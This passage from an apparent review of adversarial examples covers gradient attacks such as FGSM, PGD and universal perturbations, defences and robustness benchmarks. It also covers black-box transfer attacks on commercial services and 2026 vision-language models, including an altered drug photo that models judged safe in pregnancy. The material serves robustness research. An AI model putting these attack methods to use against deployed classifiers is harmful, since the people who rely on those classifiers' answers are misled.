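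### Remedies that didn't work

Other explanations suggested simple remedies, and Goodfellow and colleagues tried three of them on MNIST. Training on noisy images should help if networks fail only because their training data lacked distorted images. Combining several networks should help if each one makes different errors. A generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart, might not be fooled by unnatural patterns.

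| Model | Error under FGSM (ε = 0.25) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary maxout network | 89.4% |
| Trained with each pixel randomly moved up or down by ε | 86.2% |
| Trained with random changes of up to ε per pixel | 90.4% |
| Twelve networks together, attack aimed at all of them | 91.1% |
| Twelve networks together, attack aimed at one | 87.9% |
| Generative model | 97.5% |

Training on noise fails because, by the arithmetic above, random changes to 784 pixels typically move the score by 0.14, so the training data almost never includes a change that moves it by 3.92. The failure of the twelve networks is evidence that adversarial examples don't come from the quirks of individual networks, since an attack designed for one of them worked nearly as well against the group as an attack designed for all twelve. The generative result is weaker evidence because it comes from one model, and Goodfellow and colleagues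 leave open that some other kind of generative training might help.

The RBF network did better, mainly because its confidence was very low when it was wrong. But RBF units handle ordinary variation between images poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks with similar units, every model that resisted the attack also did badly on its own training data. They concluded that making networks easy to train is in tension with making them hard to fool.

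### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accepted the formula εmn but rejected the conclusion. The effect of the perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score, if the weights and pixels keep their usual values. If typical scores are around 2, a shift of 3.92 can easily change the label. With twice as many pixels, the shift doubles to 7.84, but typical scores also double to 4, so the label is no easier to change.

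They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear support vector machine on each version. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of the test images. Fooling each classifier on 99% of the digits required a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

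The experiment shows that higher resolution alone does not make a classifier easier to fool. But stretching a digit adds pixels and hardly any new information, whereas a large photograph contains many faint details that a small one lacks. A classifier that relies on thousands of these details could still be easier to fool.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In each 100-by-100-pixel image, the left half was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and people would also place that image halfway between the classes. This result contradicts the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in many dimensions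 is enough to produce adversarial examples. For them to occur, the classifier must also use its inputs in a way that people don't.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose each image has only two features. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second always lies between −0.001 and 0.001. A classifier that uses only the first feature is always right, and an attacker has to move an image by 1 to reach its boundary. Now take the score

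s = x₁ + 100x₂

On real images, the second term never exceeds 0.1, so every label stays correct. But an attacker can cancel the first feature by changing the second feature by 0.01. The boundary has tilted towards the direction in which the data barely vary, and it now passes 100 times closer to the images with no loss of test accuracy.

They derived a similar result for normally distributed data. If the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels.

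Whether training produces such tilts depends on regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Tanay and Griffin trained classifiers on the 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation. They measured tilt as the angle from a simple reference classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the nearer average image. With the strongest regularisation, the angle was about 4 degrees, and the perturbations needed to fool the classifier looked like traces of the other digit. With the weakest, the angle was about 83 degrees, and the perturbations were smaller and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

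They suggested that adversarial examples for deep networks also come from overfitting, but they did not test this on deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had already objected to such explanations because models that overfit in different ways have no obvious reason to agree on the same wrong class. Even in the linear case, regularisation didn't always help. After a standard rescaling that gave every direction equal variance, the classifier had a good test error of 1.5%, yet a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it.

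### How far the linear approximation holds

Later measurements support the linear approximation for very small perturbations. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient to predict the smallest perturbation that would change a network's answer on each MNIST test image. The predictions were accurate when the required perturbation was small and less accurate when it was large.

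They also found that the error caused by FGSM grew roughly in proportion to ε across a wide range of models, including linear ones and a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. They attribute this to the many images on which a network's two highest scores are almost equal, so that a tiny change reverses their order. All the ImageNet models they tested lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of accuracy at an ε of only 0.2/255. Such near-ties can account for the steady growth in errors, but how far a given ε moves the scores still depends on how steeply they change with the pixels, which the linear argument is meant to explain.

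For larger perturbations, the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found adversarial examples in directions where the linear approximation based on that gradient predicts a lower loss, and found more of them as they raised the limit on perturbation size. Neither local linearity nor boundary tilting has won general acceptance. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still list both among the proposed explanations and describe the persistence of adversarial examples as a mystery.

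### Training against the attack

Whatever its merits as evidence, FGSM was fast enough to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its perturbed copy:

½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε sign(∇J(x)))

Adversarial training recalculates the perturbations as the weights change, so the network always trains against its own current weaknesses. On MNIST, it reduced a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also helped a larger network classify ordinary digits, with an average test error of 0.78% compared with 1.14% without it. The trained network was still overconfident when it misclassified adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 81.4%.

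The 17.9% figure applies only to the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues showed that, with larger limits, networks trained on FGSM examples learn to handle that narrow set of perturbations and have no resistance to an attack that takes several steps. They therefore described the goal as a contest in which the attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation and the training algorithm picks the weights θ that keep the resulting loss low:

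min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It starts from a random point within the limit ε and repeats small FGSM steps. If a step moves any pixel more than ε from its original value, PGD moves that pixel back to the limit. The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255.

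An attack like this could stop at a low peak of the loss and miss a much higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but almost equally high. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better, although an isolated higher peak could still exist.

Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. The MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 98.8% and an accuracy of 89.3% under the strongest attack, at an ε of 0.3. Small networks that could learn the digits with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. A robust boundary needs a more complicated shape because it has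 to stay outside a whole box of possible images around each example.

### Defences that stronger attacks undid

Many other defences appeared to do as well or better, but few held up under closer testing. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018. All nine were claimed, without proof, to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, reducing accuracy to 0% for four of them and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three.

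Some defences cleaned up each image before classifying it, using a step with no usable gradient. Because the cleaned image looks much like the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the clean-up as normal but calculated the gradient as if the clean-up had left the image unchanged. Against defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't depend on hiding the gradient, and it kept 47% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a hidden gradient, such as single-step attacks beating multi-step ones, or random guessing finding errors that a gradient attack misses.

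The same problem still affects published scores. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* lists it as the most robust CIFAR-10 model on that basis. However, RobustBench also reports that accuracy falls to 73.10% under an attack that treats the added step as Athalye and colleagues proposed.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

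The table shows the leading model from selected years on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to RobustBench's list as of April 2026. It uses the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has reached against each model.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
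| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) was still in first place when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* appeared in June 2026. Even the best model fails on more than a quarter of test images. Results are much lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The top model there has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. On ImageNet, where the limit is only 4/255, *VanillaBench* reports an average robust accuracy of 46.69% for 30 models.

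Robust models also lose accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* compares each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design and finds an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 comes within about a point of the ordinary network in the table, but it is 5.8 points behind the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.50%.

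Training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that attacking each image with ten steps multiplies the computation in a training step by nine. Their best model used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to classify pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. They fitted curves to the results of hundreds of models of different sizes, and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited training data, up to a billion times as many as their best model used. They assume current methods and extrapolate a long way, so a better training method could make the estimate obsolete.

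To find out why the curves level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions. The team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class, and that some of these clearly showed a different one. For example, one altered image of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people.

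This fits a conjecture in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that adversarial training removes the tilt in the boundary. An attacker would then no longer be able to exploit directions in which real images barely vary, and would have to change what the picture shows. Images altered that much are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the correct label has changed. Excluding them raises the best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The labels came from only three colleagues, but they suggest that a limit of 8/255 is too large for some images, and that part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself.

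## Fooling a model the attacker has never seen

The attacks behind these robust accuracy figures use the model's gradient. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers doesn't reveal the gradient, so outsiders need a black-box attack. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that examples made for one digit-recognition network sometimes fooled another, but they had built all the networks themselves. In 2016, researchers began to attack commercial services whose inner workings they didn't know.

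### A surrogate trained on the victim's answers

An attacker could train a surrogate on images like those the victim was trained on, but collecting and labelling tens of thousands of images is expensive. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) instead started with about 100 images, labelled them with the victim's predictions, and trained a first surrogate on them.

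This surrogate is poor. It has to copy the victim's decision boundary, so it improves most with labels for images near that boundary, where the victim's answer is about to change. The surrogate's own gradient roughly indicates where the boundary is. The attacker adds a copy of each image, shifted in the direction to which the surrogate is most sensitive, queries the victim for the copy's label, and trains the surrogate again. Each round doubles the number of images, so from 100 images, three rounds take 800 queries and six take 6,400. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing the new images with random noise, but surrogates trained on those didn't learn to imitate the victim.

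"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained deep networks for its customers. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got access to a classifier without being told its design. MetaMind trained it on 90% of the digits and reported 94.97% accuracy on the rest. The researchers then trained two surrogates, one starting from 150 MNIST test images and the other from 100 digits they drew with a laptop trackpad. The surrogates were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on the first and 78.72% of those made on the second. The trackpad result shows that the attacker doesn't need any of the victim's data.

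A surrogate's accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well its adversarial examples transferred. In a similar experiment with road signs, examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two surrogates with 71.42% accuracy. This is plausible because a surrogate can misclassify many images and still have a boundary that lies in the same direction as the victim's.

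In a follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) attacked digit classifiers they had trained on services from Amazon and Google. Both classifiers had a test accuracy of about 92%. The surrogate was either a deep network or logistic regression, which is the same kind of linear model as the softmax classifier in the previous section. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that each classifier misclassified.

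| Queries | Surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 800 | Deep network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 2,000 (refined method) | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 2,000 (refined method) | Deep network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| 6,400 | Deep network | 96.78% | 97.17% |

With 800 queries, the simpler surrogate did better against both services. Papernot and colleagues later read in Amazon's documentation that its service also used logistic regression, so their surrogate happened to be the same kind of model as the victim. They never learned what Google used. They also retrained the Google classifier with adversarial examples added to its training data, but examples from a new surrogate still fooled it 94.2% of the time after 800 queries and 100% after 6,400.

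These experiments show that keeping a model secret doesn't protect it, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The attacked models were weak digit classifiers, and each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white, nearly ten times the later standard of 8/255. The percentages also include the roughly 8% of digits that the services got wrong without any attack.

### Decision trees and other kinds of model

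Most earlier transfer experiments involved at least one neural network. Papernot and colleagues also tested transfer between quite different kinds of model, all trained on MNIST. One was a decision tree, which labels an image by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than some threshold. Although a tree has no gradient for an attacker to follow, it misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial examples made for a logistic regression model. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them.

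Deep networks were the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source of the examples. Taking a majority vote of five different kinds of model gave only limited protection, since examples made for logistic regression still fooled the group 44.14% of the time.

The figures for examples made on decision trees can't be compared with the rest. Papernot and colleagues adjusted the other attacks to make changes of similar total size, averaging 11.5% on their scale, but they couldn't do this for the tree attack, whose changes averaged 1.05%. Its examples may have transferred less often only because they were altered less.

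### Several surrogates at once

Digits are an easy case, with ten classes and small grey images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*. They used five networks: three ResNets with different numbers of layers, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which have other designs. They chose 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly and gave each a target label far from its real content.

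For each network, they first made examples on one of the other four, then on all four together by searching for a perturbation that worked on the average of the four networks' outputs. The table gives success rates against the network left out. The last row gives the root mean square change in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Network under attack | Any wrong label, one surrogate | Any wrong label, four surrogates | Chosen label, one surrogate | Chosen label, four surrogates |
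|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |
| Size of change | about 23 | about 17 | about 23 | about 30 |

Untargeted examples transferred easily even from one surrogate, while targeted ones hardly ever did, partly because most changes to an image lead to only a few of the possible labels. Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, the gradient of VGG-16 and a random one. No network gave the resulting plane of images more than 21 different labels out of 1,000. An attacker who will accept any error can use whichever label is nearby, but one who wants a particular label has to find a much rarer direction, which may not work on another network.

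Untargeted attacks succeeded more often with four surrogates even though they changed the images less, which is strong evidence that the extra networks helped. The targeted comparison is harder to interpret because the four-surrogate images were altered more. But Liu and colleagues also tried larger targeted changes with a single surrogate and saw no improvement, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain the difference.

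They reasoned that an image which fools several networks is more likely to fool another one, because it can't depend on the quirks of any single network. They also found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, but such gradients can still have a part in common that an attack could use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each network's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 5, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. The cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients is then 1/26, or about 0.04, so the gradients are almost perpendicular despite the shared part.

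If the attacker moves an image a distance of 1 along one surrogate's gradient, the linear approximation says that the loss of an unseen network rises by

1/√(1² + 5²) ≈ 0.20

When the attacker averages the gradients of four surrogates, the common part keeps its length of 1, but the private parts partly cancel and their average has a length of only 2.5. The same distance along the averaged gradient raises the unseen network's loss by

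1/√(1² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.37

This is nearly twice as much. For comparison, a random perturbation of the same length to an ImageNet picture typically changes the loss by about 0.013. So even a small common part is enough for transfer, and adding surrogates makes it a larger share of the perturbation. One explanation for the common part is that networks learn the same fragile features from their data.

Liu and colleagues then sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial service that describes pictures with its own set of labels. Unlike Papernot and colleagues, they didn't train the victim or query it to build a surrogate. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the real content for 57% of the targeted images made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four networks. It gave labels close to the chosen target for 2% and 18% respectively. For example, its labels for a picture of rose hips altered towards the class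 "stupa" included "Buddha" and "temple". The researchers judged the matches themselves. The four-network images were again more heavily altered.

Later attacks got better results from a single surrogate. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, examples made on a ResNet-50 with a basic multi-step version of FGSM fooled the ResNet 99.6% of the time, but fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different design, only 7.5% of the time. Single-step FGSM fooled the ResNet much less often (49.2%) but the transformer slightly more often (11.9%). The extra steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data.

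In the benchmark's tests of altered inputs, the most successful method raised the transformer's error rate to 90.6% with the same surrogate and limit of 16/255. Many of the stronger methods average gradients over altered copies of the image, which may work much like averaging over several networks. Progress has been less steady than the number of papers suggests. Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods, which their inventors had compared with weak alternatives, did no better than older ones.

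### Commercial models in 2026

By 2026, many people were using vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences, to check facts and compare products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested whether the old methods still worked on these models. Their surrogates were public CLIP models, which turn pictures and text into lists of numbers so that a picture and a matching description are close together. The researchers altered each photograph until several CLIP models placed it close to a different picture or phrase, then showed it to commercial models. They deliberately used only standard techniques, including the multi-surrogate approach of Liu and colleagues. In most tests, they changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range.

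One test used eight photographs of well-documented historical events, altered to match the phrase "fake news". For each photograph, each model was asked five times whether the event was real. Another test used 90 images made from photographs of ten public figures, each altered so that CLIP would match it to one of the other nine.

| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the intended wrong person | Failed to name the right person |
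|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | – | – |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The identity test excludes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refused to name people. Against the other models, targeted attacks again succeeded much less often than untargeted ones, but far more often than the 0 to 4% that Liu and colleagues saw with one surrogate.

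Some of the errors could be dangerous. The researchers altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to match a prenatal supplement. Five of six models classed it as safe to take during pregnancy in every trial, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug. This test needed a limit of 32/255, four times the usual one, because the models could read the name on the box.

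Printed text was the most consistent obstacle. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed against every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked better, but still failed if the question directed the model to the text. Long answers could also reveal the attack. When asked whether Tylenol was safe in pregnancy, Grok wrongly warned against it, but later mentioned Roaccutane, the drug that the altered picture was meant to match.

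An attentive person could see many of the perturbations, especially in high-resolution images. The researchers also chose suitable pairs of pictures by hand, so the rates don't estimate how often an arbitrary attack would work. But a real attacker could try several versions on a private account and publish only the one that succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues note that perturbations meant to make a model ignore its rules transfer unreliably, but those that make it see the wrong thing transfer well. They suggest that the second kind act on concepts that many vision systems represent similarly. When they started from random noise and searched for an image to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the resulting image showed a recognisable smoking figure and fragments of the words. This is only one picture, but it fits the idea that the perturbations contain some of the target's visible content.

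### How well the surrogate matches the target

If transfer depends on what two models have in common, the choice of surrogate should matter a great deal. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira tested this in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026), using 60 networks that classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. The networks combined six designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of deepfake training data. Pretraining, the general training a network receives before it learns its final task, used either ImageNet or face recognition.

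Mamede and colleagues altered 2,000 manipulated pictures against each detector, within a limit of 8/255, and tested them on the other 59. They used a version of AutoAttack and a second attack that looks for perturbations that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise. The table shows how many percentage points transfer rose when two detectors shared a characteristic and the other measured characteristics were held fixed.

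| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Deepfake training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad type of design | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Shared pretraining was the best predictor of transfer for the second attack and ranked second for AutoAttack. Fine-tuning a network for a new task therefore doesn't seem to remove all the weaknesses it acquired in pretraining. This matters because many developers start from the same public models, which attackers can also download.

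The study also shows that a target can look robust because the surrogate is badly matched to it. Averaged over all pairs, AutoAttack's examples transferred only 7.21% of the time and the second attack's 19.52%, though both attacks fooled the detectors more than 99% of the time with full access to them. Mamede and colleagues then counted an image as a success if a perturbation from any other detector, made with either attack, fooled the target. The average success rate rose to 96.37%. It was 64.48% when they excluded surrogates that had the target's exact design or had been trained on all the deepfakes in its training data.

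These higher figures are upper limits, since an attacker would have to know which of many perturbations works or be able to test them on the target. The stricter test still allowed surrogates with the same pretraining, one of the strongest predictors of transfer, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do without that advantage. But a low transfer rate from one surrogate shows only that its examples failed. A better-matched surrogate might succeed, just as a stronger white-box attack might succeed where a weaker one failed.

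Surrogates also work better when they are adversarially trained, according to *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025). The researchers made adversarial examples on four small network designs, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each, and tested the examples on larger ImageNet networks. Adversarially trained targets averaged 48.09% accuracy on examples from ordinary surrogates and 13.16% on examples from adversarially trained ones. For ordinary targets, the averages were 32.88% and 26.58%.

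Testing the robust targets only with ordinary surrogates would have made them look much safer than they were. However, the perturbation limit in this test was 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in the targets' adversarial training, so the result doesn't show that such networks fail within the limit they were trained for. The robust targets were also only about 59 to 69% accurate before the attack.

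Awad and colleagues offer an explanation based on maps of the pixels that most influenced each network. For a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and the background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape should affect more networks than one that disrupts a texture only some of them use. The maps cover only a few examples, so they illustrate this explanation but don't really test it.

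Transfer can also reveal weaknesses that a white-box test misses. In their first paper, Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a digit network with FGSM at a limit of 0.15 and attacked it at 0.3. FGSM with full access to the network fooled it 10.12% of the time, but examples from a surrogate fooled it 38.54% of the time. The training had hidden the useful gradient, as in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, but the surrogate's gradient still led to the same errors. When they trained the network at a limit of 0.3, surrogate examples of that size fooled it only 1.31% of the time.

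### Comparing success rates

Success rates can be compared only when the perturbations are the same size. In one experiment by Papernot and colleagues, examples from a surrogate fooled a digit network 22.35% of the time when each pixel could change by 0.25, and 85.22% when it could change by 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that a change of 4/255 to one picture made most of the models they tested switch their preference between two smartwatches, but attacks aimed at a particular identity almost never worked at that size.

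The boundaries around the anemone fish picture suggest why the size of a perturbation matters so much. Liu and colleagues found that the five networks' boundaries roughly coincided at some distance from the original picture. Closer in, VGG-16 alone had a small hole in the region it labelled correctly. A small perturbation that lands in the hole fools only VGG-16, while a larger one can cross the boundary the networks share. Following VGG-16's gradient far enough fooled ResNet-152 on every test image, but some images needed a root mean square change of about 81 out of 255.

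The attack on Amazon's model could change each pixel by up to about 77/255 and succeeded if the model output any wrong digit. The attack on Grok 4.2 could change each pixel by at most 8/255 and had to make the model name one particular person. The difference in success rates, 96.19% against Amazon and 54.4% against Grok, is therefore not evidence that commercial models have become more robust.

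## One perturbation that fools a classifier on most images

The attacks described so far need a separate search for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that would change a network's answer on most images, including ones the attacker has never seen. An attacker can compute such a pattern in advance and then just add it to each new image.

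### Two conditions and an algorithm

A universal perturbation v has to meet two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε

share of images x with f(x + v) ≠ f(x) is at least r

The first condition limits the size of the perturbation v to at most ε. The second requires the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose label changes when v is added, to be at least r. If ε is too small or r too high, no perturbation meets both conditions.

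The algorithm builds v up from a set of sample images:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to the next image. If the label has already changed, move on to the following image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that pushes the image over its decision boundary, and add this change to v.
4. If v is now over the size limit, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. Under a Euclidean limit, this shortens v to length ε. Under a maximum-norm limit, it cuts every value larger than ε back to ε.
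5. After all the images, measure the fooling rate. If it is below r, go through the images again.

Step 3 is close to the problem Szegedy and colleagues faced in 2013, and it has no exact solution for a deep network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, a fast approximation that some of them had developed earlier. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat, moves the image straight towards it, and repeats until the label changes.

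In a simple example, three images have two pixels each, and a perturbation v adds v₁ to the first pixel and v₂ to the second. The label of image 1 changes when v₁ reaches 1, that of image 2 when v₂ reaches 1, and that of image 3 when v₁ + v₂ reaches 2. If all three images are drawn at the origin, a single arrow v represents the perturbation for all of them.

| Image visited | Extra change | v afterwards | Images fooled |
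|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | none needed | (1, 1) | 1, 2 and 3 |

The result, (1, 1), has a Euclidean length of √2, or about 1.41. No shorter perturbation fools all three, because v₁ and v₂ must both be at least 1.

With a limit of 1.2, no allowed perturbation fools image 3, since the shortest perturbation with v₁ + v₂ = 2 is also (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Images 1 and 2 can each be fooled separately, but fooling both takes the same length of 1.41. The best possible perturbation therefore fools one image out of three, but the algorithm doesn't find it. After image 2, it shortens (1, 1) to about (0.85, 0.85), which fools none of the images, and further passes leave the perturbation close to that point. The algorithm can miss a solution because each step considers only one image.

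### Six ImageNet networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested them on 50,000 others. Under the maximum norm, each colour value could change by up to 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. This is two and a half times the limit that RobustBench later set for ImageNet, but the perturbations were still hard to see in most images. Under the Euclidean norm, a perturbation could have a length of up to 2,000, while the images had an average length of about 50,000.

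| Network | Images used to compute v (maximum norm) | Unseen images (maximum norm) | Unseen images (Euclidean norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 84.5% |

The fooling rates on unseen images are within two percentage points of those on the images used to compute the perturbation v. Because v is fixed, the altered test images are random draws from a single distribution, ImageNet photographs with v added. By Hoeffding's inequality, a fooling rate measured on 50,000 of them is within 0.7 percentage points of the true rate at least 95% of the time. A network can therefore have high test accuracy on ordinary photographs and very low accuracy on altered copies that people can barely distinguish from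 the originals.

A fooling rate counts changed labels rather than errors. Suppose a network labels 70 of 100 images correctly, and a perturbation changes 80 labels, of which 60 were correct and 20 were wrong. If 5 of the wrong labels become correct, the fooling rate is 80% and the accuracy is 15%, from the 10 correct labels that didn't change and the 5 that became correct. An attacker can measure the fooling rate without knowing the right labels, but subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the accuracy.

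A perturbation computed from only 500 images, or one for every two classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images. The perturbation therefore changes the predicted labels of many images from classes that were not used to compute it.

The perturbations also fooled other networks. The next table gives the fooling rate of each perturbation (rows) on each network (columns).

| Computed on | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
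|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 73.1% | 78.3% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 39.2% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

Perturbations transferred best between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, but even in the weakest pairing the perturbation fooled the second network on 39.2% of images. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled every other network on more than half of the images. An attacker who knows only that a network classifies photographs could start with the VGG-19 perturbation.

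Each network also has many universal perturbations. Visiting the sample images in a different order produced a new one for GoogLeNet each time. The five that the researchers compared looked alike but were almost perpendicular as vectors of pixel values, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two.

### Retraining on the perturbations

Training a network on pictures that contain universal perturbations only partly protects it against new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, then trained it for five more passes through the data, with a 50% chance of adding one of the ten to each picture. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before. When they repeated the procedure, the rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

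Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, find this unsurprising, because a network trained on a fixed set of perturbations learns to resist only those. Adversarial training avoids this problem by recalculating the perturbations, but computing a new universal perturbation at every step is slow. One such method took 20 times as much computation as ordinary training. A later method avoids most of that extra computation by keeping one perturbation throughout training and improving it slightly with each update to the network's weights.

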